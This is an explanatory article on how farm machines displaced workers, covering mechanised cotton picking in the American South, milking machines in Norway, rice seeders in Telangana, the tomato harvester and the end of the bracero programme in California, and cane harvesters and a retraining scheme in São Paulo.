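Mechanised plantations needed few operators. In 1951 Tractor Plantation had 22 tractor drivers, but managers trusted only eight of them with a picking machine or a combine harvester. Its eight picking machines did the work of nearly 80 families. Most operators had a helper, so a machine usually needed two people during the harvest to do work that had taken several dozen pickers.

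Tractor driving took little training. A man could get the job if he could keep the tractor in the row. The picking machine was harder to run, and Tractor Plantation opened a school for drivers in the autumn of 1951.

Many of the new jobs went to people who already lived on the plantation. Sixteen of the 22 drivers were Black, and 12 of those had either grown up there or lived there for at least ten years. The other six drivers were "Displaced Persons", refugees whom the plantation had brought in about two years earlier. Black workers fared better here than Gunnar Myrdal had predicted in *An American Dilemma*, his 1944 study of race in the United States. He expected prejudice to keep them off expensive machines, because such a responsible job would have to carry a white man's pay. Prejudice had already kept Black workers off such machines in the Appalachian coal mines. But these figures cover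 only one plantation, and women seem to have had no part in the new work. The plantation gave some drivers' wives three acres of cotton to tend for a share of the crop, to encourage their families to stay.

Many drivers left anyway. Of the 13 on the plantation's payroll in 1945, only four still drove tractors there in 1951. Five had moved north, two had died violently or by accident, one was in prison and one had gone to another plantation. The supervisor estimated that the plantation kept about 40% of the drivers it trained. Of those who left, nearly 40% went to northern industrial cities and about 20% found work in the Delta driving bulldozers or road-building machines. Unlike most pickers, these men had a skill that other employers wanted.

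### Where the pickers went

Many displaced pickers did not go far. Some moved to nearby towns and cities and returned to the fields as day laborers. In the 1950s, buses from Memphis carried a large share of northern Arkansas's harvest workers to the fields each morning. These workers no longer got housing and credit from a landowner, and as machines spread they lost the day work too.

The picker was also only one reason for the migration to the North. Grove and Heinicke cite Heinicke's earlier estimate that the machine accounted for at most a quarter of Black migration in the 1950s. Racial segregation and violence were strong reasons to leave regardless of changes in cotton farming.

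Growers complained that the best young men were leaving for distant cities and that women, children and older men made up more and more of the harvest workforce. Better-educated people were also more likely to leave. The machines therefore did the most harm to the groups with the least chance of finding other work.

Teenagers are a partial exception. The economist John Cogan blamed farm machinery for much of the fall in employment among Black teenagers after 1950. Robert Margo and Aldrich Finegan later showed that he had overestimated its effect, because part of the fall came from more Black teenagers staying at school. Teenagers who were in school instead of picking cotton had not lost out in the way that displaced adults had.

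### Was leaving an improvement?

Wages outside farming were higher. In Alabama in 1949, factory workers earned an average of $1.75 an hour and farm workers $0.62, at 1969 prices. By 1964 the figures were $2.55 and $0.81. But a former sharecropper could not expect an average factory wage. Grove and Heinicke note that migrants rarely went straight from a farm to a factory. The two researchers also lacked the yearly figures by state needed to adjust for the risk of unemployment.

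Comparing life in the city with life on the farm after the machines arrived also makes leaving look better than it was. Persky explains that a tenant whose labour the landowner no longer needed could in theory stay by accepting a much lower income, so when he leaves, he appears to have chosen the better of two options. The question is whether he ended up better off than before his position on the farm collapsed.

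The best evidence that individuals gained by leaving the South comes from an earlier period. William Collins and Marianne Wanamaker linked the census records of more than 5,000 men from 1910 to 1930 and found that Black men who left gained a great deal, even though they had been somewhat better off to begin with. These men left when northern factories were short of workers, and machines had not taken their jobs.

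The evidence for this period describes whole populations and does not separate people displaced by machines from other Black city-dwellers. Leah Boustan estimated in 2009 that Black workers in the North would have earned about 7% more in 1970 if the southern migrants of the previous three decades had not come. She concluded that migration still raised Black incomes overall, but at a cost to Black workers already in northern cities. Robert Fairlie and William Sundstrom, cited by Grove and Heinicke, found that a gap between Black and white unemployment opened and widened in the same era. David Cutler, Edward Glaeser and Jacob Vigdor found that segregation in American cities increased as migrants arrived, which worsened housing and schooling that were already poor.

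On average, workers who moved north probably earned more than they had as pickers, though they ran a higher risk of unemployment. The same cannot be said of those who stayed. Grove and Heinicke note that the old cotton belt still had some of the deepest rural poverty in the country decades later, and they think displaced workers who never left may be part of the reason.

Governments did little to help either group. Federal and state agencies paid for much of the research behind mechanised cotton farming, but petitions for retraining or relocation aid for farm workers failed.

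The machines may also have helped Black southerners indirectly. Alston and Ferrie argue that planters had opposed federal welfare programmes because they wanted workers to depend on their employers, and dropped their opposition once they no longer needed cheap field labour. Grove and Heinicke think the same change weakened resistance to civil rights laws. Within each region, Black workers' pay improved little relative to white workers' before 1965, so any such gains came mostly after the hand harvest had ended. Younger people had longer to benefit from them than the former pickers did.

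## Milking machines in Norway and rice seeders in India

Few studies follow women who lost farm work to machines. Two recent ones look at tasks done almost entirely by women, and they appear to disagree. *Gender-Biased Technological Change* (Ager, Goñi and Salvanes, 2023) found that young Norwegian women eventually earned more where milking machines had taken over their work. *Labor Market Effects of Agricultural Mechanization* (Brownstone, 2025) found that women in the Indian state of Telangana lost work and pay when farmers began using a cheap rice seeder, and saw no sign that they found other jobs.

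### Milking by hand and by machine

On Norwegian farms, men worked in the fields, while women ran the house and the cowshed. Dairying was the largest branch of farming, and unmarried women aged 16 to 25 often worked as milkmaids. Ager and colleagues quote a historian of rural Scandinavia who writes that people thought the idea of a man milking cows "laughable, or even heretical".

Norway lifted its import restrictions on farm equipment in 1951, and the number of milking machines rose from 6,357 to 39,924 during the decade. The number of women in hired farm work fell by 80% between 1948 and 1961. One person could milk seven or eight cows an hour by hand, compared with 30 in a milking parlour with eight workstations by 1964. Small farms could also afford the machine. In 1950 it cost about 2,000 kroner, roughly a female servant's yearly wage and a fifth of the price of a tractor, and it was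 worth buying for as few as four cows.

Men took the one obvious new job the milking machine created, which was operating it. Hired young women lost their work first, followed by the farmer's unmarried sisters, aunts and cousins, and finally his wife. The machine could also free up time for women who stayed on the farm. In Finland, Forslund, Meriläinen and Zipfel (2026) found that women's share of local council seats rose faster between 1930 and 1972 in places that adopted more milking machines.

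### How Ager and colleagues measured the effect

Norway's population registers give each resident a permanent number, so women who changed their surname on marriage stay in the data. Ager and colleagues used them to follow about 380,000 women who were born in the countryside and were aged 16 to 25 in 1930, 1940, 1950, 1960 or 1970. They measured each woman's exposure to the machines by multiplying two figures for her municipality of birth:

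exposure = cows per farm in 1929 × milking machines per farm when she was aged 16 to 25

They then compared women of different ages from the same municipality, and asked whether their lives changed more in places where exposure rose more.

The cow numbers date from 1929, before the milkmaids left, but farms may have bought machines because milkmaids were leaving. Ager and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the national number of machines instead of local numbers and got nearly the same results. In the censuses of 1900 and 1910, before the machines came, women from dairy districts were no more likely than others to leave farming or move to a city.

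These checks don't fully rule out the pull of jobs in the towns. After the war, offices, schools and hospitals there hired many more women. Even without the machines, these jobs may have attracted more women from dairy districts, where women depended most on farm work, than from elsewhere. The 1900 and 1910 censuses can't be used to test for this because the jobs did not yet exist.

### Losses first, gains later

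Norway's tax records begin in 1967, so Ager and colleagues could follow yearly incomes from the start of working life only for women who turned 16 in 1970. In the first three years, women from the more exposed half of municipalities had incomes 26% to 36% lower than women from the other half. The difference was not significant after ten years, and after twenty the women from the more exposed half had incomes about 25% higher.

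The early loss is less clear than these percentages suggest. Ager and colleagues averaged the logarithm of income, a measure that falls steeply when someone has no income. After three years, the share of women with no income was 3 percentage points higher in the exposed municipalities. If those women would otherwise have earned about 10,000 kroner a year, that alone would lower the measure by about a quarter. Some of the women without an income were probably still studying. In 1960, too, young women in places with more milking machines were more likely to be students.

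These women were also new entrants. There were already 40,000 milking machines in 1960 and only 10,000 more by 1970, so most of the women probably never had a milking job to lose. Nobody can trace the yearly earnings of 1950s milkmaids, because no tax records from those years survive in the registers.

The final version of the study appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2026 and covers about 725,000 men and women. According to the American Economic Association's *Technological change and the transformation of women's work in the twentieth century* (2026), it ranks people by income, which makes the result less sensitive to incomes of zero. For each extra milking machine per farm, women dropped 4 to 13 places out of 100 in the first five years. They began to recover around the fifteenth year. One machine per farm is a very large difference, since the average rural municipality had only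 seven per 100 farms over 1930 to 1970.

The long-term results cover all the women in the 2023 study. The table shows the effect of raising exposure by one standard deviation.

| Outcome in adulthood | Change | Change relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Worked in farming | −2 points | −20% |
| Moved to a town or city | +0.8 points | +2% |
| Moved to another county | +1.1 points | +3% |
| Finished upper secondary school | +0.5 points | +3% |
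| High-skill job (women outside farming) | +0.4 points | +3% |
| Low-skill job (women outside farming) | −0.6 points | −2% |
| Income rank, usually at age 45 | +0.7 to 0.8 places out of 100 | – |

The effects are small partly because they are averages for all rural women, including those who would never have milked for a living. In a Japanese review of the final version, *技術革新は女性の労働をどう変えたか*, 孔 (2026) reports that women from exposed places also had fewer children, had them later, and were more likely to work in the public sector.

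Ager and colleagues think the gain in income most likely came from women who moved to cities, but their figures suggest that the extra movers alone can't explain it. Exposure raised the share of women who moved to a city by 0.8 percentage points and the average income rank by 0.7 to 0.8 places. If only the extra movers had gained, each would have had to climb about 90 to 100 places, from the bottom of the income distribution to the top. Women who would have left anyway must have gained too, perhaps because they stayed at school longer. Some of the rise may also come from women who left unpaid work on a family farm for paid work.

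The children of exposed women also did slightly better. They were 0.3 percentage points more likely to finish upper secondary school, and their income rank was about a fifth of a place higher. In most other studies, by contrast, children suffer when a parent loses a job, and Eisner found that farm boys in American tractor counties got less schooling.

### Were the women who moved better off?

Ager and colleagues explain the gain with a model of moving costs. Some women could already have earned more in a city but stayed because leaving was expensive or meant losing the support of their families. When machines lowered the value of women's farm work, these women moved and their pay rose. The abstract of the final version, in NHH's *Gender-Biased Technological Change* (2026), gives the same explanation.

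Higher pay in a city may not have left a displaced milkmaid better off. A hypothetical milkmaid earns 3,000 kroner a year on a farm and could earn 3,600 in a city. But she would give up a quarter of her city pay to avoid the costs of moving, so the city job is worth only 2,700 to her and she stays. A machine then cuts her farm pay to 2,500, and she leaves. Her pay has risen by 600 kroner, but by her own reckoning she is 300 worse off. As in Persky's argument about southern tenants, the fair comparison is with her life before the machine arrived.

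The conclusion changes if the barrier was something she did not herself value, such as her parents' disapproval, or if she underestimated what the city could offer. The women's earnings in the tax records are not enough to tell which of these accounts is right.

### Why men were affected differently

Milking machines did not replace work that Norwegian men usually did. When tractors did, rural men could turn to construction, fishing and forestry, where their existing skills were useful. The eldest son also usually inherited the farm, which gave some men another reason to stay. Young women had few such choices in the countryside, because jobs in teaching, child care and offices were mostly in towns, and many required more schooling.

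To separate the effects of the two machines, Ager and colleagues included men and measured exposure to tractors in a similar way, using horses per farm in 1929. Tractors pushed both men and women out of farming, while milking machines pushed out only women. Neither machine clearly changed men's later incomes. Milking machines narrowed the income gap between men and women from the same areas by about 0.6 places on a 100-place income ranking. Other jobs nearby therefore protected men at first, but also gave them less reason to study or move to a city.

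### The rice seeder in Telangana

Farmers in Telangana usually raise rice seedlings in a nursery and hire women to plant them by hand in a flooded field. It takes about ten women to plant an acre in a day, and the work accounts for about a fifth of the cost of growing rice. The women spend hours crouching in mud, exposed to snakes, mosquitoes and waterborne disease.

A drum seeder is a plastic device that a farmer rolls over wet, level ground to drop soaked seeds in rows, so nobody has to transplant seedlings. Brownstone's *When is agricultural mechanization most effective for development* gives its price as $65. Farmers had mostly ignored it because they could not rent one locally and did not know how to control weeds in fields sown this way. Transplanters' pay had risen by nearly 45% after inflation in ten years, as irrigation spread and farmers planted more rice, and village leaders complained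 of a labour shortage.

Brownstone worked with the state government to offer rice seeder rentals and training in 205 villages chosen at random from 342. The other 137 continued to receive the usual farm advice. A rental cost 250 rupees a day, about $3. He surveyed about 2,200 farmers and held phone interviews with 1,400 women from the rolls of India's rural workfare scheme, which offers manual jobs at a daily wage.

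He randomised villages instead of farmers because only 2.5% of the women worked outside their village during the main season. Each village is therefore close to a separate labour market. If some farmers in a village stop hiring transplanters, the trial can detect the effect on women who work for neighbouring farmers.

The table shows results for the 2023 main season. The figures come from Brownstone and from *Leveraging Local Governments to Support Rice Mechanization in India*, a summary by ATAI, the initiative that helped fund the trial.

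| | Comparison villages | Villages with rentals |
|---|---|---|
| Land sown with drum seeders, per village | 14 acres | 50 acres |
| Farmers using a drum seeder | 1% | 4% |
| Transplanters' pay per acre | 5,777 rupees | 5,441 rupees |
| Rice profit per acre | $216 | $236 |
| Days of workfare that transplanters wanted but could not get, in two weeks | 4 | 6 |

The extra land sown by seeder was only about 5% of a typical village's rice area, but the switch removed about 400 days of transplanting work per village. Farmers reported hiring 7% less female labour per acre. Output barely changed, because land and water limit how much rice a village can grow, so higher production did not create work to replace the lost days. The seeder also created hardly any new jobs, since farmers could use it themselves and existing officials ran the rentals and training. More weeding might have given the women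 some work back, but their total hired days still fell.

Pay per acre fell by 6% even though few farmers had changed their methods. Once seedlings are ready, farmers have only a short time to plant them out, and pay jumps when many farmers need workers at once. The seeders reduced this peak demand. The median rate stayed the same, but farmers paid very high rates less often. Farmers who still transplanted by hand also saved money, and the women who worked for them lost some of their best-paid days.

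Transplanters were as likely as before to get some transplanting work in the season, so women mostly lost days of work to the machine rather than whole jobs. Brownstone found no evidence that they replaced those days with work in other villages or outside farming. The women wanted more workfare jobs, but official records show no increase in the number offered. The workfare scheme often closes during the busiest farming periods, when transplanters would have needed it.

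Some of the women's families gained from the device. More than half of female farm labourers in these districts come from households that own land, so a woman might lose wages while her husband's farm made a larger profit. Brownstone estimates that the poorest fifth of households lost income overall and the largest landowners gained most.

The women's answers about their husbands reflect this divide. In villages with rentals, 40% of the women said their husbands would let them work outside the village, compared with 50% elsewhere. The difference was about 9 points smaller for women who transplanted every season. Brownstone suggests that richer farming families could afford to keep women at home, while families that lost wages had more reason to let them look for work outside the village. But women were equally likely to work outside the village in both groups of villages.

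### What made the difference

The two studies may disagree largely because they cover different lengths of time. The Norwegian women also earned less at first, and a study that stopped in 1973 would have reported a loss, much as Brownstone did after one main season. He says his trial is too short to show whether displaced transplanters will find better jobs. He cites research suggesting that rice regions in Italy, where farmers gave up transplanting by hand in the 1950s, later had more women in work and in politics. Those women may not have been the former transplanters.

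Age is the best-supported explanation, because the final Norwegian study compared women of different ages. 孔 reports that the effects were concentrated among those aged 16 to 25. Women aged 36 to 45 were barely affected, and some were more likely to work in farming. The long-run gains therefore went mainly to women young enough to change course, which is similar to the pattern among American telephone operators. Brownstone does not report results by age, so his trial cannot show whether younger transplanters coped better.

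Norwegian women from places exposed to milking machines were more likely to move to towns with a university or college. The machines also caused more women to leave places without a secondary school or college than places with one. Schooling was clearly one of their routes to better jobs, but the study can't show how much they would have gained without it. In the University of Mannheim's *Job loss due to milking machines*, Ager says that the need to teach workers new skills "cannot be overemphasized". His evidence is about young women who stayed in or returned to education, so it is of little use for judging how retraining would work for a 45-year-old.

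Neither study can isolate the effect of other jobs being available. Norway's economy grew by about 4% a year after the war, and its public services later hired many women. Every woman in the Norwegian study lived in that economy, so the study has no comparison group of displaced milkmaids who faced a shortage of jobs. Ager and colleagues think new work in manufacturing and services mattered most, and they warn that women displaced elsewhere may not benefit.

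In Telangana, Brownstone could only simulate better job opportunities, using a model based on the trial. If women could move more easily into other work, pay for transplanting would fall less, so more farmers would find the seeder worth using. In this simulation, the share of farmers using it rises from 3.4% to 9.1%. Offering government jobs to half the displaced workers also speeds up adoption, but Brownstone assumes those jobs produce nothing, so the economy gains less.

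In *Leveraging Local Governments to Support Rice Mechanization in India*, J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, describes plans for a pilot to help displaced women find jobs. Telangana has also made rural buses free for women, which could make it easier for them to reach work in other villages.

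## Tomato and sugar-cane harvesters, and payment or retraining for the workers they replaced

Help for the displaced rice transplanters of Telangana is still only a plan. In California, economists calculated whether the savings from the tomato harvester could have covered the pickers' lost wages. In the Brazilian state of São Paulo, the sugar industry retrained some of the cane cutters whom machines were replacing.

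### The tomato harvester

California's growers hired large seasonal crews to pick tomatoes for ketchup, sauce and juice. These workers had little legal protection. In the 1930s, lobbyists for growers and food processors persuaded the government to exclude farm workers from new rules on minimum wages, maximum hours and workers' compensation, according to *Contradictory Impacts*, The Henry Ford museum's history of the tomato harvester.

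Researchers at the University of California developed the harvester together with a tougher-skinned tomato that ripened all at once. The machine cut the whole plant, shook off the fruit and carried it along belts. Workers riding on the machine, most of them women, picked out the green and damaged tomatoes. Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, cite an estimate that the harvester roughly doubled what each worker could harvest. A horse-powered threshing machine brought a fivefold gain. The tomato harvester's gain was smaller partly because so many people still had to sort the crop. The harvester was also too rough for tomatoes sold fresh.

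Growers could buy harvesters from the late 1950s, but few did while they could hire Mexican guest workers. Machines picked less than 5% of California's canning tomatoes in 1964 and about 95% by 1968. The political theorist Langdon Winner, in his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, gives an estimate that mechanisation had eliminated 32,000 jobs in the tomato industry by the late 1970s. He adds that the number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Mexican guest workers had held many of the 32,000 jobs, and a change in the law had sent them home before most growers bought a harvester, so the figure is not a count of displaced Americans.

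From the mid-1970s, growers fitted their harvesters with electronic sorters that detected a tomato's colour and knocked out the green ones. Many of the women who rode on the machines then lost their jobs too, about ten years after the harvester had created those jobs.

### The end of the bracero programme

Between 1942 and 1964, agreements with Mexico allowed American farmers to hire braceros, seasonal workers who usually stayed six weeks to six months. At its height the programme supplied almost half a million workers a year. President Kennedy said it was "clear" that the programme harmed American farm workers' pay and employment. In 1962 his administration raised the wage farmers had to pay braceros, and the Johnson administration ended the programme on 31 December 1964.

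Clemens and his co-authors tested whether American workers gained. They collected monthly counts of seasonal farm workers and quarterly farm wages for each state, many of them from government archives. They measured how much labour each state stood to lose using the braceros' share of its seasonal farm labour in 1955, well before the programme ended. The share was over 20% in Arkansas, Arizona, California, New Mexico, South Dakota and Texas. They then compared how wages and employment changed after 1964 in states that had relied heavily on braceros and in states that had used few or none.

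Their model predicts that if farmers had kept the same equipment, methods and crops, farm wages would have risen by about 0.4 times the braceros' share of the workforce, or about 12% in a state where that share was 30%. If farmers had been free to change only the amount of equipment they used, the rise would have been about 3%.

Neither happened. After 1964 farm wages in the states with many braceros rose at about the same rate as in the states with few, and more slowly than in the states with none. The difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero, but the estimates were precise enough to rule out even the 3% rise. The number of Americans doing seasonal farm work did not rise in the states that lost the most braceros either. In 1966 the Secretary of Labor, citing rising employment in three states, claimed that the change had created "tens of thousands of jobs" for Americans.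 But Clemens and colleagues found a similar rise in states that had never had braceros.

Mexicans without permits probably did not replace the braceros in large enough numbers to keep wages down. Government records show that over 99.5% of the braceros who arrived in 1963 and 1964 went home, and arrests at the border did not rise much in the next few years.

Clemens and colleagues favour mechanisation as the explanation. When some growers pick by hand and others by machine, a shortage of workers can lead more growers to switch to machines instead of raising pay. In their model, wages stay the same as long as both methods remain in use. The economists Lamar Jones and James Christian had predicted much the same in 1965.

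Tomatoes fit this account. California growers bought harvesters rapidly once the programme ended, while growers in Ohio, which was unaffected by the change, did not. Where no suitable machine existed, as for lettuce, strawberries and asparagus, growers could only pay more or grow less. Clemens and colleagues examined six crops that machines could not yet harvest. For five of them, output in the states that had relied on braceros fell sharply compared with other states and stayed lower.

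The result for wages and employment is better supported than the explanation for it. The result rests on data from 46 states over many years, while the explanation depends largely on comparing one crop in two states, with some similar signs in cotton and sugar beet. Clemens and colleagues call the evidence for the explanation suggestive. They also checked whether growers gave up the programme because harvesters were ready. Members of Congress from the states with the most braceros supported the programme to the end, which suggests that growers had not.

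Cotton growers had also turned to machines after losing workers, but that took decades, while tomato growers switched in about four years. The American pickers who were supposed to benefit from the braceros' departure therefore had little time to do so. Counts of workers by state can't show whether the people who picked tomatoes in 1964 later earned less.

### Could the pickers have been paid?

Schmitz and Seckler (1970), in *Mechanized Agriculture and Social Welfare*, estimated that the tomato harvester's gross return to society was about 1,000% of public and private spending on its research and development, or about ten dollars for each dollar spent. They concluded that the return would still have been highly favourable if the displaced workers had been compensated for their lost wages.

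The gross figure includes all the savings on the harvest as gains, although much of that money had been workers' pay. Whether the savings could compensate the pickers depends on what they earned afterwards. Suppose a harvest costs $16 million in wages by hand and $6 million by machine, of which $4 million goes to sorters and $2 million to the machinery. Growers save $10 million, but the wage bill falls by $12 million. If the displaced pickers earn $6 million in other jobs, they lose $6 million, and the growers could cover the whole loss and keep $4 million. If the pickers find no other work, they lose $12 million, which is more than the savings could cover.

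Nobody compensated the tomato pickers. According to Schmitz and Seckler, this was because the pickers were unorganised and so didn't demand compensation. Organising might not have been enough, since the coal miners' union did little for members who lost their jobs.

Deciding whom to pay would also have been difficult. *Labor Displacement and Public Policy* points out that about 700,000 people did some paid farm work in California each year, most of them for less than ten days. Most had other income, so they lost relatively little when a machine took over one crop. A compensation scheme could exclude these casual workers, or include them and encourage people to do a few days' farm work to qualify.

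That is a good argument against paying everyone who had ever picked tomatoes, but a weaker one against paying people who had relied on the harvest for much of their income. Basing payments on earnings from before the machine arrived would remove the incentive to sign up for a few days' work. It would also require reliable records of who had worked where, which are hard to get for seasonal crews.

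### The lawsuit against the University of California

Critics of the harvester turned to the university because it had used public money to help develop the machine. Science for the People's *No Hands Touch the Land* describes a state Assembly hearing at which Michael Linfield, of the United Farm Workers union, asked for a halt to labour-displacing research until the state had studied the social effects and arranged compensation for displaced workers. James Kendrick, the university's vice-president for agricultural sciences, told the committee that none of the university's 1,500 agricultural scientists was analysing the impact of its research.

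In 1979, the California Agrarian Action Project, a group that worked for small farmers and the rural poor, and a number of farm workers sued the university. They accused it of favouring large agricultural businesses through its machinery research. According to Science for the People, they asked the court to stop the university from spending public funds on research that would reduce farm workers' jobs.

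By the time the case came to judgment, the courts had disposed of all but one claim, which concerned the Hatch Act of 1887, a federal law that funds agricultural research at state institutions. In 1987 Judge Raymond Marsh ordered the university to set up a process to ensure that it considered each group the law was meant to help when it spent Hatch Act money. It had to give "primary consideration" to the small family farmer. The university's lawyer told the Los Angeles Times, in *UC Ordered to Alter Focus of Farm Research*, that no court had read the law this way in a hundred years.

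The university won its appeal on 25 May 1989. In *California Agrarian Action Project, Inc. v. Regents of the University of California*, the California Court of Appeal held that the Hatch Act did not require any such process. Neither the act nor its legislative history mentions small family farmers. The Department of Agriculture, which administers the money, had approved the university's procedures for reviewing research, and Congress had passed a separate law to support research for small farms. The judges also noted that the trial court had never found that Hatch Act money paid for research that harmed anyone.

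Even if the university had lost, the displaced pickers would have gained little. The order put small farmers first, and they had employed pickers too. It also covered only Hatch Act money, and all federal funds together made up 3% of the research station's budget. *Setback for Research*, a Los Angeles Times comment on the 1987 ruling, accepted that the tomato machine had helped to concentrate growing on a few big farms, but noted that nobody had proved the suspected conflicts of interest. By 1989 the case no longer concerned payment for the pickers.

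### How machines took over cane cutting in São Paulo

São Paulo grows more than half of Brazil's sugar cane, which mills turn into sugar and ethanol. From the early 1960s, mills burned the fields before the harvest to remove the leaves and straw, which let cutters cut two or three times as much cane in a day. Baccarin (2019), in *Efeitos ambientais, sociais e econômicos de mudanças tecnológicas recentes na cana-de-açúcar*, describes the work as very punishing. Cutters made thousands of repeated movements a day in strong sun while breathing soot. Employers paid them by weight, which encouraged them to work until they were exhausted, and some fainted.

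*Mechanical sugar harvest increases unemployment in Brazil*, in the Manitoba Co-operator, reports that about 70% of the cutters came from other states. Most of these migrants were small farmers from northern Minas Gerais or the poor north-east, and they went home after the harvest.

In the late 1990s most mill owners defended burning by arguing that it kept thousands of poorly educated people in work. They dropped the argument when ethanol exports took off after 2003 and foreign buyers seemed likely to object to the smoke. A 2002 state law had already set deadlines to end burning by 2021 on land that machines could work and by 2031 on the rest. In 2007 the mill owners' association, UNICA, agreed with the state government to bring these forward to 2014 and 2017. Because cutting unburnt cane by hand was so slow, ending burning in practice meant switching to machines.

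The mills had other reasons to buy harvesters. Sugar and ethanol prices were high, the national development bank was lending freely, and machines could work through the night. Cutters were also becoming harder to recruit. Average real earnings in the São Paulo metropolitan area rose by about 37% between 2003 and 2014, while unemployment fell from 9% to under 3%. Some cutters must therefore have left for better jobs before a machine could replace them.

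Machines harvested 33% of the state's cane area in the 2007–08 season and 93% in 2018–19.

### Jobs lost and new roles

Baccarin counted jobs in the state's sugar and ethanol companies using the records that Brazilian employers must file with the labour ministry. The figures are monthly averages, in thousands.

| Type of work | 2007 | 2017 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled cane work, mostly cutting and planting | 178.5 | 55.5 | −123.0 |
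| Operating farm machines | 24.3 | 41.5 | +17.2 |
| Transport and maintenance | 32.7 | 58.7 | +26.0 |
| Work inside the mills | 40.2 | 42.6 | +2.4 |
| Administration | 16.3 | 20.9 | +4.6 |
| Other | 24.1 | 20.5 | −3.6 |
| Total | 316.1 | 239.8 | −76.3 |

The companies added about one machine operator for every seven unskilled jobs that disappeared. Including all the new drivers, mechanics and other transport and maintenance staff, they added about one job for every three lost. That is more than in most of the earlier episodes, but it is an upper limit because some of these jobs may have moved from other companies. Baccarin suggests that some mills replaced hired lorries with their own, and brought repair work back in-house so that mechanics could be on call day and night.

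The scale effect was small. The area under cane grew by 19% over the decade, but output grew by only 2.5%. This was partly because of dry years and mills short of cash, and partly because the machines compacted the soil and sometimes tore up the roots from which the next crop grows.

More than 123,000 people probably lost work, because monthly averages understate how many people worked at the seasonal peak. In 2007 the companies employed more than twice as many unskilled cane workers during the harvest as in December. By 2017 the peak was only 35% higher than the December figure. The remaining unskilled jobs often involved supporting the machines, for example by cleaning and greasing them or gathering cane they had left behind.

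The share of unskilled cane workers who were over 50 rose from 11% in 2007 to 20% in 2013, and the share who were women also rose. Baccarin thinks younger people with more schooling found it easier to get the better-paid jobs, leaving manual work to older people and to women, who faced more discrimination.

### Did factories absorb the cutters?

Costa, Lima and Nunes are more optimistic in *Industrializing Agriculture*, which covers 2000 to 2010 and uses the slope of the land as an instrument for mechanisation. Where mechanisation was one standard deviation higher, employment in manufacturing linked to farming rose by 3.5 percentage points, with most of the gain going to unskilled workers. Manufacturing unconnected with farming did not grow.

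Mansur and Galvão (2026), in *How São Paulo's sugarcane burning ban drove economic and social development*, report more results from what appears to be a version of the same research. Where mechanisation went furthest, income per person rose by nearly 6%, unemployment fell by about 24% and poverty fell by about 13%. Mansur and Galvão conclude that workers left the fields and "were absorbed by factories".

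The local figures don't establish that, because they would look the same if cutters from the north-east stopped coming and São Paulo residents took the factory jobs. The migrants' losses would then appear in their home towns, and *Mechanical sugar harvest increases unemployment in Brazil* reports rising unemployment in one of them, Princesa Isabel.

Baccarin's count of unskilled cane workers fell by 38,000 between 2007 and 2010 and by another 85,000 by 2017, so most of the loss came after the study ended. The industry was also expanding until 2010, and companies opened 82 mills in south-central Brazil in four seasons. Between 2011–12 and 2016–17 they opened 11 and closed 62.

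The boom is also a problem for the method. If companies built their new mills near flat land because harvesters could work there, some of the factory jobs came from high ethanol prices and would have appeared somewhere in the state without the harvesters.

### Following the workers

Moraes and Gilio (2026), in *Socioeconomic Effects of Proalcool*, used the same kind of employment records for the whole of Brazil, but followed individuals. Of the people who did farm work for the sugar and ethanol industry in 2008, 58.1% had no formal job in 2016. Of those who did have one, 49.8% had moved to another industry and 8.9% to mill or office work in the same one. In round numbers, out of every 100 farm workers:

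| Situation in 2016 | Workers |
|---|---|
| No formal job | 58 |
| Formal job in another industry | 21 |
| Mill or office job in the sugar and ethanol industry | 4 |
| Farm job in the sugar and ethanol industry | 17 |

The last figure is what remains after subtracting the others, and it probably includes cutters who became machine operators.

Some of the 58 in every 100 farm workers without a formal job would have retired, gone back to their own small farms or found informal work, which the records leave out. Brazil was also in a deep recession by 2016. The closest available comparison is with the industry's mill and office staff, about 30% of whom had no formal job eight years later. The farm workers' share was about 28 percentage points higher. But the mill and office staff already had more schooling and steadier work, so machines probably account for only part of the gap.

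Moraes and Gilio also report that between 2008 and 2016 the number of jobs held by people with one to five years of school fell by 59%, while the number held by people with ten to twelve years rose by 19%. Average monthly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $431 to $522 for the first group and from $623 to $773 for the second. The remaining jobs paid better, but these averages cover only people working in the industry at each date, so they don't show what cutters earned after losing their jobs.

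The cutters' children seem to have had more choice of work. In a 2012 survey that Moraes and Gilio describe, cane workers had an average of five years of schooling and their children 8.4. Only 29% of the children worked in farming, compared with 43% of the children of other farm workers. Most of them grew up while people still cut cane by hand, so the harvesters can't explain much of these differences.

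### The RenovAção retraining scheme

UNICA started a retraining scheme called RenovAção ("renewal") in 2009 with Feraesp, the main union of São Paulo's cane cutters. According to UNICA's announcement, *Solidaridad Network joins Brazilian sugarcane industry in retraining sugarcane cutters*, the scheme could train up to 7,000 people a year, both cutters and other residents of the towns around the mills. Most courses prepared people for jobs at the mills, often with the new machines, though some were for work in other industries. The Inter-American Development Bank supported the scheme, and companies including the farm-chemicals maker Syngenta sponsored it.

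Sources disagree about how many people the scheme trained. Baccarin gives about 20,000 for 2009 to 2012. Editora Gazeta's *Anuário Brasileiro da Cana-de-açúcar 2016* (2016), an industry yearbook, gives 6,650 for 2010 to 2015. The larger figure may include courses that individual mills ran. By 2017, 123,000 unskilled jobs had disappeared, so the scheme trained about one person for every six jobs lost on the higher count and one for every eighteen on the lower. Not all of the trainees had been cutters.

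According to the yearbook, more than 78% of the trainees had found new work. The training may not be the reason, since nobody compared them with similar cutters who had not taken a course, and the mills had good reason to train people they already meant to hire. Baccarin notes that the number trained up to 2012 was close to the number of machine operators the mills hired. He concludes that the training met the companies' immediate needs and that the government showed little concern for the majority who lost their jobs.

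Evidence on what the trainees earned afterwards is indirect. Workers with ten to twelve years of school earned about 48% more in 2016 than those with one to five, which is a rough guide to the pay gap between skilled and unskilled jobs in the industry. A short course might have closed part of that gap for a cutter, but it could not replace five or more missed years of school, and many other employers in the state would also have looked for that schooling.

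### Self-steering tractors and picking robots

The women who sorted tomatoes on California's harvesters kept those jobs for only about ten years, and the new jobs in Brazil's cane fields may not be permanent either. Baccarin reports that the most advanced mills use drones to mark out planting lines and self-steering tractors to follow them, while office staff track each machine's position and performance by satellite. So far the operators have stayed in the cab. The number of farm-machine operators in the state's sugar and ethanol companies stopped growing after 2014, but by 2017 it had fallen by only 2%.

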